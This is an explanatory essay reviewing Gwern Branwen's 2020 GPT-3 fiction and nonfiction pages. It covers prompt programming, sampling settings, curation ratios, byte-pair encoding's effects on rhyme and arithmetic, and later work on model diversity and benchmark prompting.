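# Gwern's "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" and "GPT-3 Nonfiction" as an early record of what language models could do

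## What did Gwern test in 2020, and how good was the writing?

"GPT-3 Creative Fiction" and "GPT-3 Nonfiction" are long, heavily annotated web pages by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and independent researcher. They collect text that Gwern generated with GPT-3, a language model, along with Gwern's explanations for its failures. The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to selected outsiders through a beta service that June. Gwern was one of these early testers and had already been trying to get neural networks to write poetry.

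GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. That is about 116 times as many as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reported that greater size much improved few-shot performance, which is how well a model does a task when given only a few worked examples. The usual method until then was fine-tuning, further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of a single task. Gwern had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry. In mid-June 2020 OpenAI's service did not yet offer fine-tuning, so Gwern could steer GPT-3 only through the prompt, the text that the model continues.

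The GPT-3 that Gwern tested was a base model, which means OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text but not to follow instructions. It only continued text, so a user who wanted an essay had to write something that an essay would plausibly follow. For example, Gwern typed a line announcing "A new essay by Gwern Branwen" and found GPT-3's imitation uncanny.

### How the model produces a sentence

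GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of about 50,000. A common word such as "nine" is a single token, while a rare word is split into several. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token poem takes 200 runs.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only four tokens can follow: "mat" at 50 percent, "floor" at 30, "roof" at 15 and "moon" at 5. Sampling means picking one at random with those probabilities, so "moon" comes up about one time in twenty. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 "mat" rises to about 68 percent and "moon" drops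 below 1 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of "mat" approaches 100 percent.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, limits which tokens the software can choose. With p at 0.9, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90 percent, and discards the rest. Here that keeps "mat", "floor" and "roof" and excludes "moon". Best-of, which Gwern shortens to BO, generates several whole completions and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest total probability. This is sensible for a trivia question but doubtful for a poem. If one completion has the cat asleep on the mat and another has it singing on the roof, best-of will usually keep the sleeping cat.

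The context window is the amount of text that the model can take into account at once. For GPT-3 it is 2,048 tokens, shared between the prompt and the completion. Gwern put this at 500 to 1,000 words, though 1,500 is closer for ordinary English prose. Either way, by the end of a ten-page story the first page is no longer in the window, so the model writes the ending without access to the opening.

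### Two pages and several layers

The fiction page came first. Gwern wrote the original version after about a week with the model, and by July 15 users of the community site MetaFilter were discussing it in a thread, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). In that month's newsletter, *July 2020 News* (2020), Gwern reported having doubled the page's length to keep up with what other users were discovering. Gwern kept adding to it for years, including a warning against a version of GPT-3 in the game AI Dungeon that had got worse in March 2021, comparisons of GPT-3 with GPT-4, and a remark dated June 2024. Readers who take the whole page as a report from the summer of 2020 will therefore mistake some later observations for predictions.

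The fiction page now opens with a long essay on prompting, sampling settings and the model's weaknesses. The samples follow, with human text in bold and GPT-3's in ordinary type. Gwern begins the nonfiction page by calling GPT-3 a breakthrough in language modeling. The page covers tasks with right or wrong answers, such as anagrams, logic puzzles and common-sense questions from the model's critics. It also includes aphorisms and pictures made of typed characters. An email edition of the posts, *Generative AI: Fiction* by Gwern Branwen, lists a reading time of 222 minutes.

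### What GPT-3 wrote

GPT-3 did best at parody. Gwern singles out its versions of the "Navy Seal" rant, a boastful threat that internet users have copied and rewritten for years, along with parodies of *Harry Potter* and a "Devil's Dictionary" of science and academic life. Gwern's favorite poems include "Uber Poem" and "The Universe Is a Glitch", which a reader later turned into a rock song. The showpiece imitates "Trurl's Electronic Bard", a story from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, with GPT-3 in the role of an inventor's machine that composes verse to any specification, however perverse.

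The dialogues give a fair idea of GPT-3's humor. Asked for a funny story about cats, it invented a cat named Bob who feels unwell and searches Google for a remedy. One search returns the line "One small step for cat, one giant leap for catkind". Gwern opens the section on the model's weaknesses with a paragraph saying that machines will never think, love or have a sense of humor, then reveals that GPT-3 wrote it.

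Longer pieces held together less well. Gwern asked for an old folk story called "The Cat Who Stole The Sun" and got a tale in which an Egyptian king buries a Book of Darkness under seven locks, the sun weakens, the crops die, and William the Conqueror eventually kills a giant by throwing the book at him. The sentences connect, and the seven locks come back at the end, but the story has no cat. In a companion piece about a war between mice and frogs, a family of mice meets one giant fish after another until "another giant fish appeared. This time it was a tiger." The frogs turn up only after Gwern asks where they are. These tales are not a full test of GPT-3, because Gwern made at least the first with Curie, a much smaller version of the model, while the largest one kept returning errors.

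In 2020, Gwern judged the samples "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful", and thought that GPT-3's average poem, given a good prompt, was better than the work of almost all teenage poets. This comparison was one person's opinion, not a measurement using a panel of readers or a collection of teenagers' poems. It carries some weight because Gwern had read a great deal of machine verse.

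### From one in a hundred to one in five

Gwern tried to measure the progress by asking how many samples a person has to read to find one worth showing to others. Benchmark scores were no help, since nobody could say what a gain of a few points meant for a short story.

| Text generator | Samples read for each one kept, by Gwern's estimate |
|---|---|
| Markov chain (picks each word from the few words before it) | Millions, for a coherent page |
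| Character-level network of the mid-2010s | Thousands, for a pleasing page |
| Smallest GPT-2, on poetry | A few hundred |
| Largest GPT-2, on poetry | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3, with a good prompt | About 5, perhaps 3 |

If each sample has the same independent chance of being good, that chance is one divided by the number in the table. The share of poems worth keeping therefore rose from 1 or 2 percent with the largest GPT-2 to between 20 and 33 percent with GPT-3. The jump is more impressive because Gwern had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but not GPT-3.

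There are other reasons to be less confident in the estimate. It counts GPT-3's attempts only "once the prompt is dialed in", so it leaves out the failures before a prompt worked. Gwern kept changing prompts and settings during the experiments. Gwern also both wrote the prompts and decided which results were good enough, and the page gives no count of everything generated. Introducing the samples, Gwern gives a second figure, guessing that they are "roughly best-of-2 on average", and says they were not selected scientifically.

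The difference between two and five matters. On average, the better of two random samples ranks at the 67th percentile of the model's output, the best of five at the 83rd, and the best of a hundred at the 99th. (The general formula for the best of n is n/(n+1).) The samples on the page would therefore rank slightly above GPT-3's typical output at best-of-2 and well above it at best-of-5. One guess may cover only the poems and the other all the samples, but Gwern does not reconcile them.

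Selected samples are good evidence that a model can do something. If GPT-3 produced a funny parody with no close match online, it was capable of writing one, and Gwern points out that anyone can search for earlier versions. But selected samples are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, since GPT-2 could in principle have filled a similar page if someone had read through many times more output. Gwern more or less concedes this, estimating that it would have taken months and probably some secret editing.

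Arram Sabeti, another early user, took a stricter approach in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. Sabeti wrote four prompts for the opening of a story, collected five stories from each and published the first results without picking among them. That took 24 attempts, because four produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Twenty openings are a small sample, but readers know how many attempts they came from and can see the dull ones next to the good ones.

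### The worst attempts

Years later, Gwern reviewed the fiction page to find which experiments had failed worst. The review mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so it dates from about then. Gwern lists some problems with rhyme and with famous poems that GPT-3 recited instead of varying, but the more interesting cases are failures of form.

GPT-3's imitations of E. E. Cummings were the worst. Gwern had tried to get it to imitate his poem about a grasshopper, which scatters its letters across the page so that a reader has to look at it as a picture. GPT-3 had learned only from a one-dimensional string of tokens. Gwern thought a model would need training on images, and perhaps on a lot of ASCII art, before anyone could expect good imitations.

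GPT-3's trouble imitating Dr. Seuss was a surprise, since the verse looks so simple. Gwern attributed it to constraints that are hard to see in the text. *Green Eggs and Ham* uses exactly 50 different words, because of a bet, and *The Cat in the Hat* reportedly uses 236. No single passage reveals such a limit, and a model that trains on a book in separate pieces never processes the whole vocabulary at once. Even a model that can state the 50-word limit may not apply it while writing. Gwern suggested spelling out the rule and having the model revise its drafts to follow it. There is some sign that this kind of problem has eased. In another experiment, Gwern answered "Mostly" to the question of whether models of 2024 could write sentences using only words that could not have appeared in any Bible.

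Epigrams and proverbs were uniformly bad, and Gwern was most pessimistic about them. Each epigram needs a new idea as well as new wording, and people find the good ones by thinking up and discarding a great many others, sometimes over centuries. A book of proverbs therefore has its own curation ratio, since it holds the best of many thousands, whereas GPT-3 had to produce epigrams one after another without revision. Gwern wrote that the problem had no viable solution "even as of June 2024", because nobody knew how to make language models search and plan as AlphaGo did when it examined many possible continuations before each move in Go. Gwern wanted a model that could think for millions of tokens and return a hundred aphorisms worth reading.

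Models that reason at length before answering reached the public within months of that remark, so its flat "no" is out of date. Gwern still sees story planning as a problem, though. Gwern (2026), in *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*, argues that text adventures run by language models go wrong when the hidden facts of the story world are fixed too early. When the player leaves the expected path, the model has to contradict itself, drift, or push the player back. Gwern proposes working backwards by keeping the events, discarding the world behind them, and inventing a new one in which the apparent mistakes make sense. In the tale of the mice, the fish that was suddenly a tiger would become a shape-shifter, and the earlier scenes would change to prepare for it. The method is only a proposal, and whether it produces better stories is an open question.

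### Good samples that are all alike

The curation ratio is based on judging samples one at a time, so a model that wrote the same excellent poem five times would get a perfect score. This hardly mattered in 2020, because the variety of GPT-3's output was a large part of its charm, but it matters a good deal for later models.

Developers now train a base model further before release. They train it to follow instructions and commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Gwern's page on *mode collapse* describes how many models' writing becomes less varied after such training. Some refuse requests for unrhymed poetry or respond with poems that drift into rhyme, whereas GPT-3 rhymed badly.

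Gwern adds that the temperature setting stops being useful, and the cat example shows how that can happen. Suppose the extra training has raised the probability of "mat" from 50 percent to 97, leaving 2 percent for "floor", 0.8 for "roof" and 0.2 for "moon". Raising the temperature to 1.5 would have lowered the original probability of "mat" to 42 percent, but it lowers the new one only to 88.

Benchmarks did little to discourage this. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern counts diversity and creativity among the weakest parts of 2024's large language models (LLMs) and complains that existing tests evaluate each answer in isolation. This complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Gwern's own 2020 ratio.

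*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave standardized creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models. Answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses. A writer who finds one model's ideas stale will therefore gain less than expected by switching to another. Tests of this kind are quite different from writing a finished story or poem, and they measure similarity across many answers, so each answer could still be good.

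Making models larger does not appear to fix their lack of variety. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for the diversity of models' output, the larger models in a family tended to give less varied answers than the smaller ones. This contrasts with the GPT-3 paper's argument that bigger models do better, which Gwern's samples had seemed to extend to fiction.

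## How much depended on the prompt and the sampling settings?

Gwern's estimate of one good sample in five applied only to prompts that already worked, and much of the fiction page explains how to find such a prompt. Gwern called this "prompt programming" and compared it to coaching a superintelligent cat, which may do a trick perfectly and then lick itself instead when asked again.

### How to write a parody prompt

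The literary parodies show how much the prompt mattered. Gwern warned that asking GPT-3 to summarize *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway might produce a dozen profane reviews of 20th-century literature. Other attempts started as parodies but turned into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Gwern's solution was to write the first two or three sentences of a parody. GPT-3 finished it and, with a complete example in its context window, went on to produce dozens more.

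This worked because a base model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. A line that mentions Harry Potter and Hemingway could come from a school assignment, a forum game or a book review. Three sentences of parody rule most of these out. Gwern suggested imagining that the prompt had arrived by email from a stranger, with no explanation. If a person might take it for a joke or spam, GPT-3 might continue it that way.

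Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned this into a general rule that a good prompt fits only the continuation the user wants. For example, after "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, a second French sentence is a natural continuation, but it is much less natural if the prompt ends with the label "English:". They called Gwern's work the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's capabilities and set out to formalize techniques that users had been sharing on blogs and social media.

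The prompt also affects quality. The four story prompts in Sabeti's *GPT-3* post had the same title and author and differed only in the line above them. The story introduced as an "award winning short story" was more polished than the one introduced as coming from fanfiction.net, which had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Training a model to predict text does not teach it to write better than the author its prompt implies.

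### Two benchmark results

Gwern argued that OpenAI had underestimated GPT-3 in its paper by using poor prompts. One piece of evidence came from Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Admit" means different things in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Half the answers are yes, so guessing gets 50 percent. OpenAI had reported a score slightly below that, and Gwern wrote that better prompting could raise it above 70 percent.

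The better prompts split the task in two. In one version, a character called Tom says the first sentence, and GPT-3 completes a line in which Tom explains what the word means. The prompt repeats this for the second sentence, and GPT-3 then answers whether the two explanations amount to the same thing. A run on August 1, 2020 got 442 of 638 questions right, or 69 percent. Some of its mistakes are understandable. GPT-3 defined "end" as "conclusion" both in "came to an inglorious end" and in "The end was exciting", so it answered yes, but the benchmark counts these as different meanings.

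Matt Brockman, an engineer at the writing-software company OthersideAI, later repeated the test with new prompts. In *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do...*, Brockman (2023) reported 60 percent for the original GPT-3, using the best of three prompt formats. With 638 questions, that is about five standard errors above guessing, so the ability was real but modest, and far below the 85 percent that Gwern gave as the best result by any system.

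The other case was French-to-English translation, which Reynolds and McDonell scored with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. On Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, a bare prompt with the labels "French:" and "English:" and no examples scored 33.3, while OpenAI's format with ten worked examples scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content into the answer. With ten examples, the score rose back to 33.4.

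The fiction page cites this as a result about GPT-3's translation ability, but Reynolds and McDonell tested only one language pair and did not use the 175-billion-parameter model. On Babbage, which is smaller than Curie, OpenAI's ten examples scored 25.1 and the bare prompt scored 23.5. None of their prompts reached the 38.3 that OpenAI had published for 64 examples on a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. The experiment does show that a few characters of formatting can matter more than ten examples.

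### Was GPT-3 learning from the examples?

Gwern described few-shot prompting as "meta-learning". On this view, GPT-3 had learned during training how to pick up new tasks, and a longer prompt worked rather like more training, although the model's weights stayed the same. Reynolds and McDonell doubted this for many tasks. They argued that ten pairs of translated sentences cannot teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must have learned French already, and the examples mostly indicated which of its abilities to use. They called this "task location".

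Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner, was skeptical at the time for related reasons. Nostalgebraist had already seen GPT-2 pick up subtle cues from a prompt, and did not think that benchmark scores with a few examples revealed a new kind of ability. On many tasks the scores rose slowly or unevenly with model size. A model trained on data that took a few days to prepare for the exact problem usually gave better results than a model without that training.

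Nostalgebraist gave Word in Context as an example of a gap between prompting and fine-tuning that seemed unlikely to close. A commenter replied that prompting alone had already closed half of it. The reply was right about the benchmark, but it did not settle whether GPT-3 could learn something new from a prompt. The successful prompt broke the task into steps that GPT-3 could already do, which is closer to task location than to learning.

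### Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence

Gwern drew a general principle from cases like these: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Reliable success on a type of problem shows that GPT-3 can solve it, but a failure may be the fault of the prompt. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test, where a high score is hard to get by accident but a child who dislikes the examiner can easily get a low one.

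Before deciding that a language model could not do something, Gwern wanted testers to rule out four common causes of error:

- **A short context window.** The model may have lost the relevant text, or the prompt may have had no room for enough examples.
- **A bad prompt.** The model may be continuing a different kind of document from the one the tester had in mind.
- **The text encoding.** GPT-3 reads tokens and not letters, which can hide what it needs for tasks such as spelling and rhyme.
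- **Random sampling.** The model may give the right answer the highest probability, and the software may still pick another.

Sampling errors are the easiest to quantify. If GPT-3 gives the correct next token a probability of 60 percent, sampling at a temperature of 1 will pick a wrong token 40 percent of the time. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token, so Gwern recommended them for questions with one right answer. For fiction, he recommended high temperatures, perhaps as high as 1.

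People can use the principle to dismiss any negative result. Gwern wrote that the question is "whether any prompt works", and nobody can try every prompt. Someone who tries enough of them will also find one that works by luck. If a model only guesses on a test of ten yes-or-no questions, a given prompt has about a 5 percent chance of scoring eight or more. If a tester tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one scores that high is about two in three.

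A prompt can also give away the answer or narrow it down. In the extreme case, the user has solved the problem and GPT-3 has only copied the solution. The usual safeguards are to choose the prompt using one set of questions and test it on another, and to include control questions that would expose a model relying on superficial cues.

Log probabilities help too, since they show how close a model came to another answer. Gwern used them on parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability however many examples Gwern added. Some other prompt might still work, but this is much better evidence of inability than a few wrong answers, and Gwern was willing to accept negative results.

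In other cases the probabilities are informative but skewed. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured a model's bias by replacing the question in the usual prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A", and then corrected for that bias. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 70 percent with the placeholder and 60 percent with a real question. Dividing each answer's probability for the real question by its probability for the placeholder, then rescaling, makes "no" the more likely answer, at about 61 percent. Such corrections raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made the choice of prompt matter less.

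### The dispute over nonsense questions

Kevin Lacker, another early user, found that GPT-3 would answer absurd questions as if they made sense. When he asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the model was only predicting how an AI would continue the conversation, and wrote a prompt that let it answer nonsense questions with "yo be real".

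Sabeti tested an expanded version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 correctly labeled 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?" It also accepted 24 of 26 sensible questions with knowable or debatable answers. But it labeled as nonsense five of the ten questions with unknowable answers, such as what was in Sabeti's pocket.

Some of GPT-3's successes also depended on the wrong cues. It first labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense questions. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the error. Sabeti then asked a reasonable question, why Hawaii has so many rainbows. GPT-3 labeled it as nonsense, and one of the prompt's nonsense examples had also mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

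The argument resumed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions, including ones about walking across the English Channel and moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. He took its earnest replies as evidence of a "mind-boggling hollowness". In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a user called rictic reported that GPT-3 could often identify such questions if the prompt allowed it to answer "yo be real".

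Commenters soon found the weakness that Sabeti had noticed. One tried the prompt on text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model correctly rejected a question about how a poppycock reveals its inner confabulation. It also rejected obscure but sensible questions about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. The commenter concluded that the model was treating anything it could not answer as nonsense.

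Another commenter reran the questions, generating 20 completions for each and keeping the most likely one. This time the model answered that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, a much better answer. Its answer to whether ten elephants could fit in a Tesla was that the question was nonsense. The commenter plausibly blamed the earlier results on bad sampling, but the model began five answers in a row with "There is no record of", so it may partly have been copying its previous answer.

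Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. As a control, Davis (2022) changed the prompt to allow "I don't know" as a third answer. GPT-3 gave that answer to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It labeled as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged it better than chance but "certainly not reliable", and acknowledged that the sample was very small.

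A deeper objection to the prompt is that announcing nonsense questions makes them much easier to spot. A LessWrong commenter guessed that one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, but that after such an announcement a reader might expect one in three. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, a reader who starts at one in three needs evidence that is 8 times likelier if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. A reader who starts at one in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 40,000 times likelier. An odd combination of words might be strong enough evidence for the first reader, but hardly for the second.

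Hofstadter's questions did not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognize nonsense, because a different prompt got a different result. The "yo be real" prompt showed that GPT-3 could recognize nonsense when given a strong hint, which is a weaker ability than the prompt's supporters wanted to show. Another commenter noted that ChatGPT, released later that year, handled Hofstadter's examples without the hint. But ChatGPT had further training, so its success does not settle what GPT-3 could do.

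### Loops and memorized poems

Even with a good prompt, GPT-3 sometimes repeated the same line or phrase indefinitely. GPT-2 had done the same, and its largest version was almost as prone to it as its smallest, so Gwern was not surprised that GPT-3's greater size hadn't fixed the problem. Oddly, searching harder for the most probable text made the repetition worse.

Best-of had a similar effect on poetry, because loops and memorized poems are both very predictable. Suppose GPT-3 assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of ten tokens in a memorized line, and 30 percent to each of ten tokens in an original line. The memorized line is then about 59,000 times more probable, so best-of will select it. If one completion in ten is a loop or a recitation, a batch of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one, and best-of will usually select it.

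The worst case was Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". GPT-3 kept returning to the original poem at every setting, even after Gwern added lines in which the vorpal sword bounces off the monster and the Jabberwock wins. For other poems, Gwern found it best to sample one completion at a time at the maximum temperature until several lines were clearly new, and only then to generate five completions and keep the most likely one. By that point the text no longer matched anything GPT-3 had memorized.

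Gwern suspected that loops come from a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model always predicts the next token of human-written text, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output. A slightly odd phrase makes the text a little less like the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable, and the errors build up. If each token had a 1 percent chance of an error the model could not recover from, only about 13 percent of 200-token poems would avoid one. Robots trained by imitation have the same problem, because a robot that has copied only good driving has never learned how to get back onto the road.

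This explains why generated text deteriorates, but not why it so often deteriorates into repetition. Part of the reason is probably that each repeat makes another more likely. After a line has appeared three times, a fourth is a reasonable prediction. Gwern was puzzled that models trained in the same way on images did not loop, that those trained on music looped much less, and that searching for the most probable output improves machine translation. In translation, at least, the source sentence constrains the output, while a model writing a poem has only the earlier lines to go on.

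Nucleus sampling, which Gwern considered an ugly hack, reduced the looping but did not eliminate it. Gwern mostly avoided the settings that penalize repeated words, because good fiction and poetry need some repetition. Gwern thought a real solution might involve backtracking when a text starts to go wrong, planning the whole piece before writing it, or using reinforcement learning to train the model on its own output.

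### What changed with later models

Training models to follow instructions made much of this craft unnecessary. The Word in Context results in OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) give a rough measure, because they cover several generations of models:

| Model | Best score with ten examples | Best score with no examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
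| text-davinci-002 | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 69% | 61% | 8 points |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The original GPT-3 needed examples to do better than guessing, while GPT-4 hardly benefited from them. The comparison is imperfect because the original model had only one attempt without examples and the later ones had three. Brockman also warned that the newer models might have been trained on the test questions, which would raise their scores under any prompt.

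A poor format could still ruin a result. In one of the ten-example formats, text-davinci-002 scored 39 percent, well below chance, and in another it scored 65 percent. Anyone who had tried only the first would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Gwern's principle matters most today in safety testing, where testers often want to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A model's failure to carry out a cyberattack in a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to help it succeed, with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. They cannot try everything, so, like GPT-3's critics, they may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability, and that mistake could now do real harm.

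## Why did GPT-3 rhyme and add badly, and was the text encoding to blame?

GPT-3 was far better than GPT-2 at satire and parody, but it had improved much less at rhymes, puns, anagrams, acrostics and arithmetic. Gwern suspected that this was because of how the software cut text into tokens. The weaker tasks all depend on the letters, sounds or digits inside a word or number, which GPT-3 usually had to infer. Users could rewrite a prompt or lower the temperature, but they could not change how the text was cut.

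### How byte-pair encoding hides letters

GPT-3's tokens come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress data. As Singh and Strouse explain in *Tokenization counts* (2024), the procedure starts with single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text. It joins the most common pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

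In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the letters "a" and "t" occur together three times, more than any other pair, so the first join creates "at". The next two joins create "the". "Cat" is now "c" plus "at", and "mat" is "m" plus "at", so a model could learn from the shared token that they rhyme. With more text, the joins continue until "cat" and "mat" each have their own token. The model then receives a single ID number for each word, and the shared ending doesn't appear in those numbers.

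The encoding splits words and numbers irregularly. The string "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" has its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary, while "Sally" may become "Sal", "l" and "y", none of which is the letter S. Depending on the surrounding text, 10 can be one token or two, and 70710 can be one or several. According to Singh and Strouse, 710 has its own token but 711 does not.

In return, BPE can encode text with as few as one token for every three characters. This was a large benefit for a model with a window of 2,048 tokens.

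### Turing's sum

Some of Gwern's best evidence came from arithmetic. In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing imagined someone asking a machine to add 34957 to 70764. The machine pauses for 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. When given the same sum, GPT-3 answered 71492, only 728 more than the larger of the two numbers.

Gwern then added commas, lowered the temperature to 0.15 and kept the most likely of 20 completions. This time GPT-3 gave the correct answer, $105,721, apparently adding the dollar sign itself. Three things had changed at once, and better sampling can recover a right answer that the model already favors, but the probabilities suggest that sampling was not the main problem. Without commas, GPT-3 gave low probabilities to all of its answers, which were always wrong, whereas the probabilities of both the numbers and the answers were much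 higher with commas.

An equation from a 2020 paper by Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti is weak evidence for the same reason. They reported that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 for x + 40000 = 100000. Gwern got the correct 60,000 by adding commas, but again with a low temperature and 20 completions. Matt Brockman tested GPT-3 more rigorously, on thousands of sums of different sizes. Commas improved its accuracy several-fold, and dollar signs improved it further.

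Gwern offered two reasons why commas might help. They break long numbers into groups of at most three digits, which makes the tokens more consistent, though not entirely, since 711 has no token of its own. They may also make the prompt resemble financial writing, where many numbers are sums of other numbers and learning addition helps a model predict the text. Adding dollar signs improved results further, which favors the financial explanation because a dollar sign does not change how the digits are grouped.

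Singh and Strouse tested these explanations separately in a later model, GPT-3.5, which groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but adding commas forces the grouping 8, 302 and 080. On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, commas raised its accuracy from 75.6 percent to 97.8 percent. Spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well. Financial writing rarely separates digits with hash signs, so the financial association hardly mattered for GPT-3.5 compared with the grouping.

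GPT-3.5's mistakes show how grouping digits from the left causes errors in addition. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer is one digit longer than either number. The two numbers start with the groups 830 and 352, which count ten-thousands, but the answer starts with 118, which counts hundred-thousands, so the groups don't line up. When the answer was longer than both numbers, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 percent, and nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote the problem with commas, it did nearly as well as when the user supplied them.

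This is strong evidence that an encoding can cause large errors in a model that can otherwise add, but only indirect evidence about GPT-3, whose tokenizer did not group digits in a fixed way. By 2023 several developers had made their number tokens more regular. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama used one token per digit, and OpenAI gave every string of up to three digits its own token.

Better models also depended less on the format. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84.4 percent without commas and 98.9 percent with them, and the June version had a smaller gap. The gap widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assumed was a smaller model.

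### Anagrams, acrostics and puns

Putting spaces between letters can help a model with words, as commas can help it with numbers. "Listen" and "silent" are anagrams, but a model that receives each as a single token cannot tell this from the tokens. If they are written as "l i s t e n" and "s i l e n t", the model receives the same six letters in a different order. Gwern found that GPT-3 was considerably better at anagrams in this format, though it used about three times as many tokens. Acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, failed in ordinary text but worked when the prompt set out the relevant letters. Some letter-string analogies improved too.

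Gwern gave no success rates for these experiments. Spacing out a word also gives the model more steps of computation, which could help for reasons unrelated to spelling. But in Singh and Strouse's arithmetic tests, extra tokens did not produce the gain when they left the digits misaligned.

Puns were harder to fix. In the conversation about Bob the cat, GPT-3 gave "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" as its best pun, because "cats" could replace "fish". Gwern then prompted it to explain a series of jokes, giving three worked examples and using up to 20 completions. In one joke, the television network Adult Swim, which broadcasts *Rick and Morty*, called its shops "Brick and Morty". GPT-3 mentioned the show and brick-and-mortar stores, but wrote that the pun was on a store and a brick in a building. Another joke was a riddle about what one melon said to the other, with the answer "Cantaloupe".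 GPT-3 wrote that the puns were on "cantaloupe" and "cantaloupes", and missed "can't elope".

GPT-3 did better when a joke depended on meaning, as Gwern's theory predicts. It could explain the joke about a chicken crossing a Möbius strip to get to the other side, which depends on the strip having only one side.

The text encoding is a less convincing explanation for errors in counting words. GPT-3 often got the length wrong when writing six-word stories, and GPT-4 still failed at similar tasks. Gwern later acknowledged that tokens might not be the cause, since they hide the letters in a word much more than the number of words in a sentence.

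### The rhyme prediction

Gwern's boldest claim was that GPT-3 could not really rhyme, because the encoding had removed information about how words sound. If so, no change to the prompt would get it to rhyme fluently, and a larger model would bring "only minor improvements". Gwern acknowledged that GPT-3 had memorized some common rhymes, so the test was whether it could find new ones or rhyme with a word the user chose.

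Many users tried to get GPT-3 to rhyme, some of them to prove Gwern wrong, and by Gwern's account they failed miserably. A later addition to the page notes that Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, could not write rhyming poetry either. This fit the prediction about scale, although Gopher was less than twice the size of GPT-3.

The reasoning behind the prediction has a gap, because a model without access to sounds may not have to learn rhymes by brute force, pair by pair, as Gwern argued it must. A neural network could instead learn from poems, song lyrics and pronunciation guides to associate each rhyming word with the same sound. For 20 words that all rhyme, it would learn 20 facts instead of 190 pairs, and it could then rhyme any two of them without having encountered them together.

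Gwern's own experiments also cast doubt on the idea that the encoding caused the bad rhymes. GPT-3 knew the International Phonetic Alphabet spelling of more English words than Gwern had expected, so Gwern tried putting phonetic spellings of rhyming words at the beginnings and ends of lines, adding notes within the lines, and spacing out the letters. None of this helped rhyme the way commas had helped arithmetic. If missing sounds were the whole problem, supplying them should have helped. Gwern could reply that GPT-3 had rarely had to write verse from phonetic notes in training, and that a prompt is a poor substitute for that practice. The experiments therefore do not refute the theory, but rhyme still lacks the direct evidence that exists for arithmetic.

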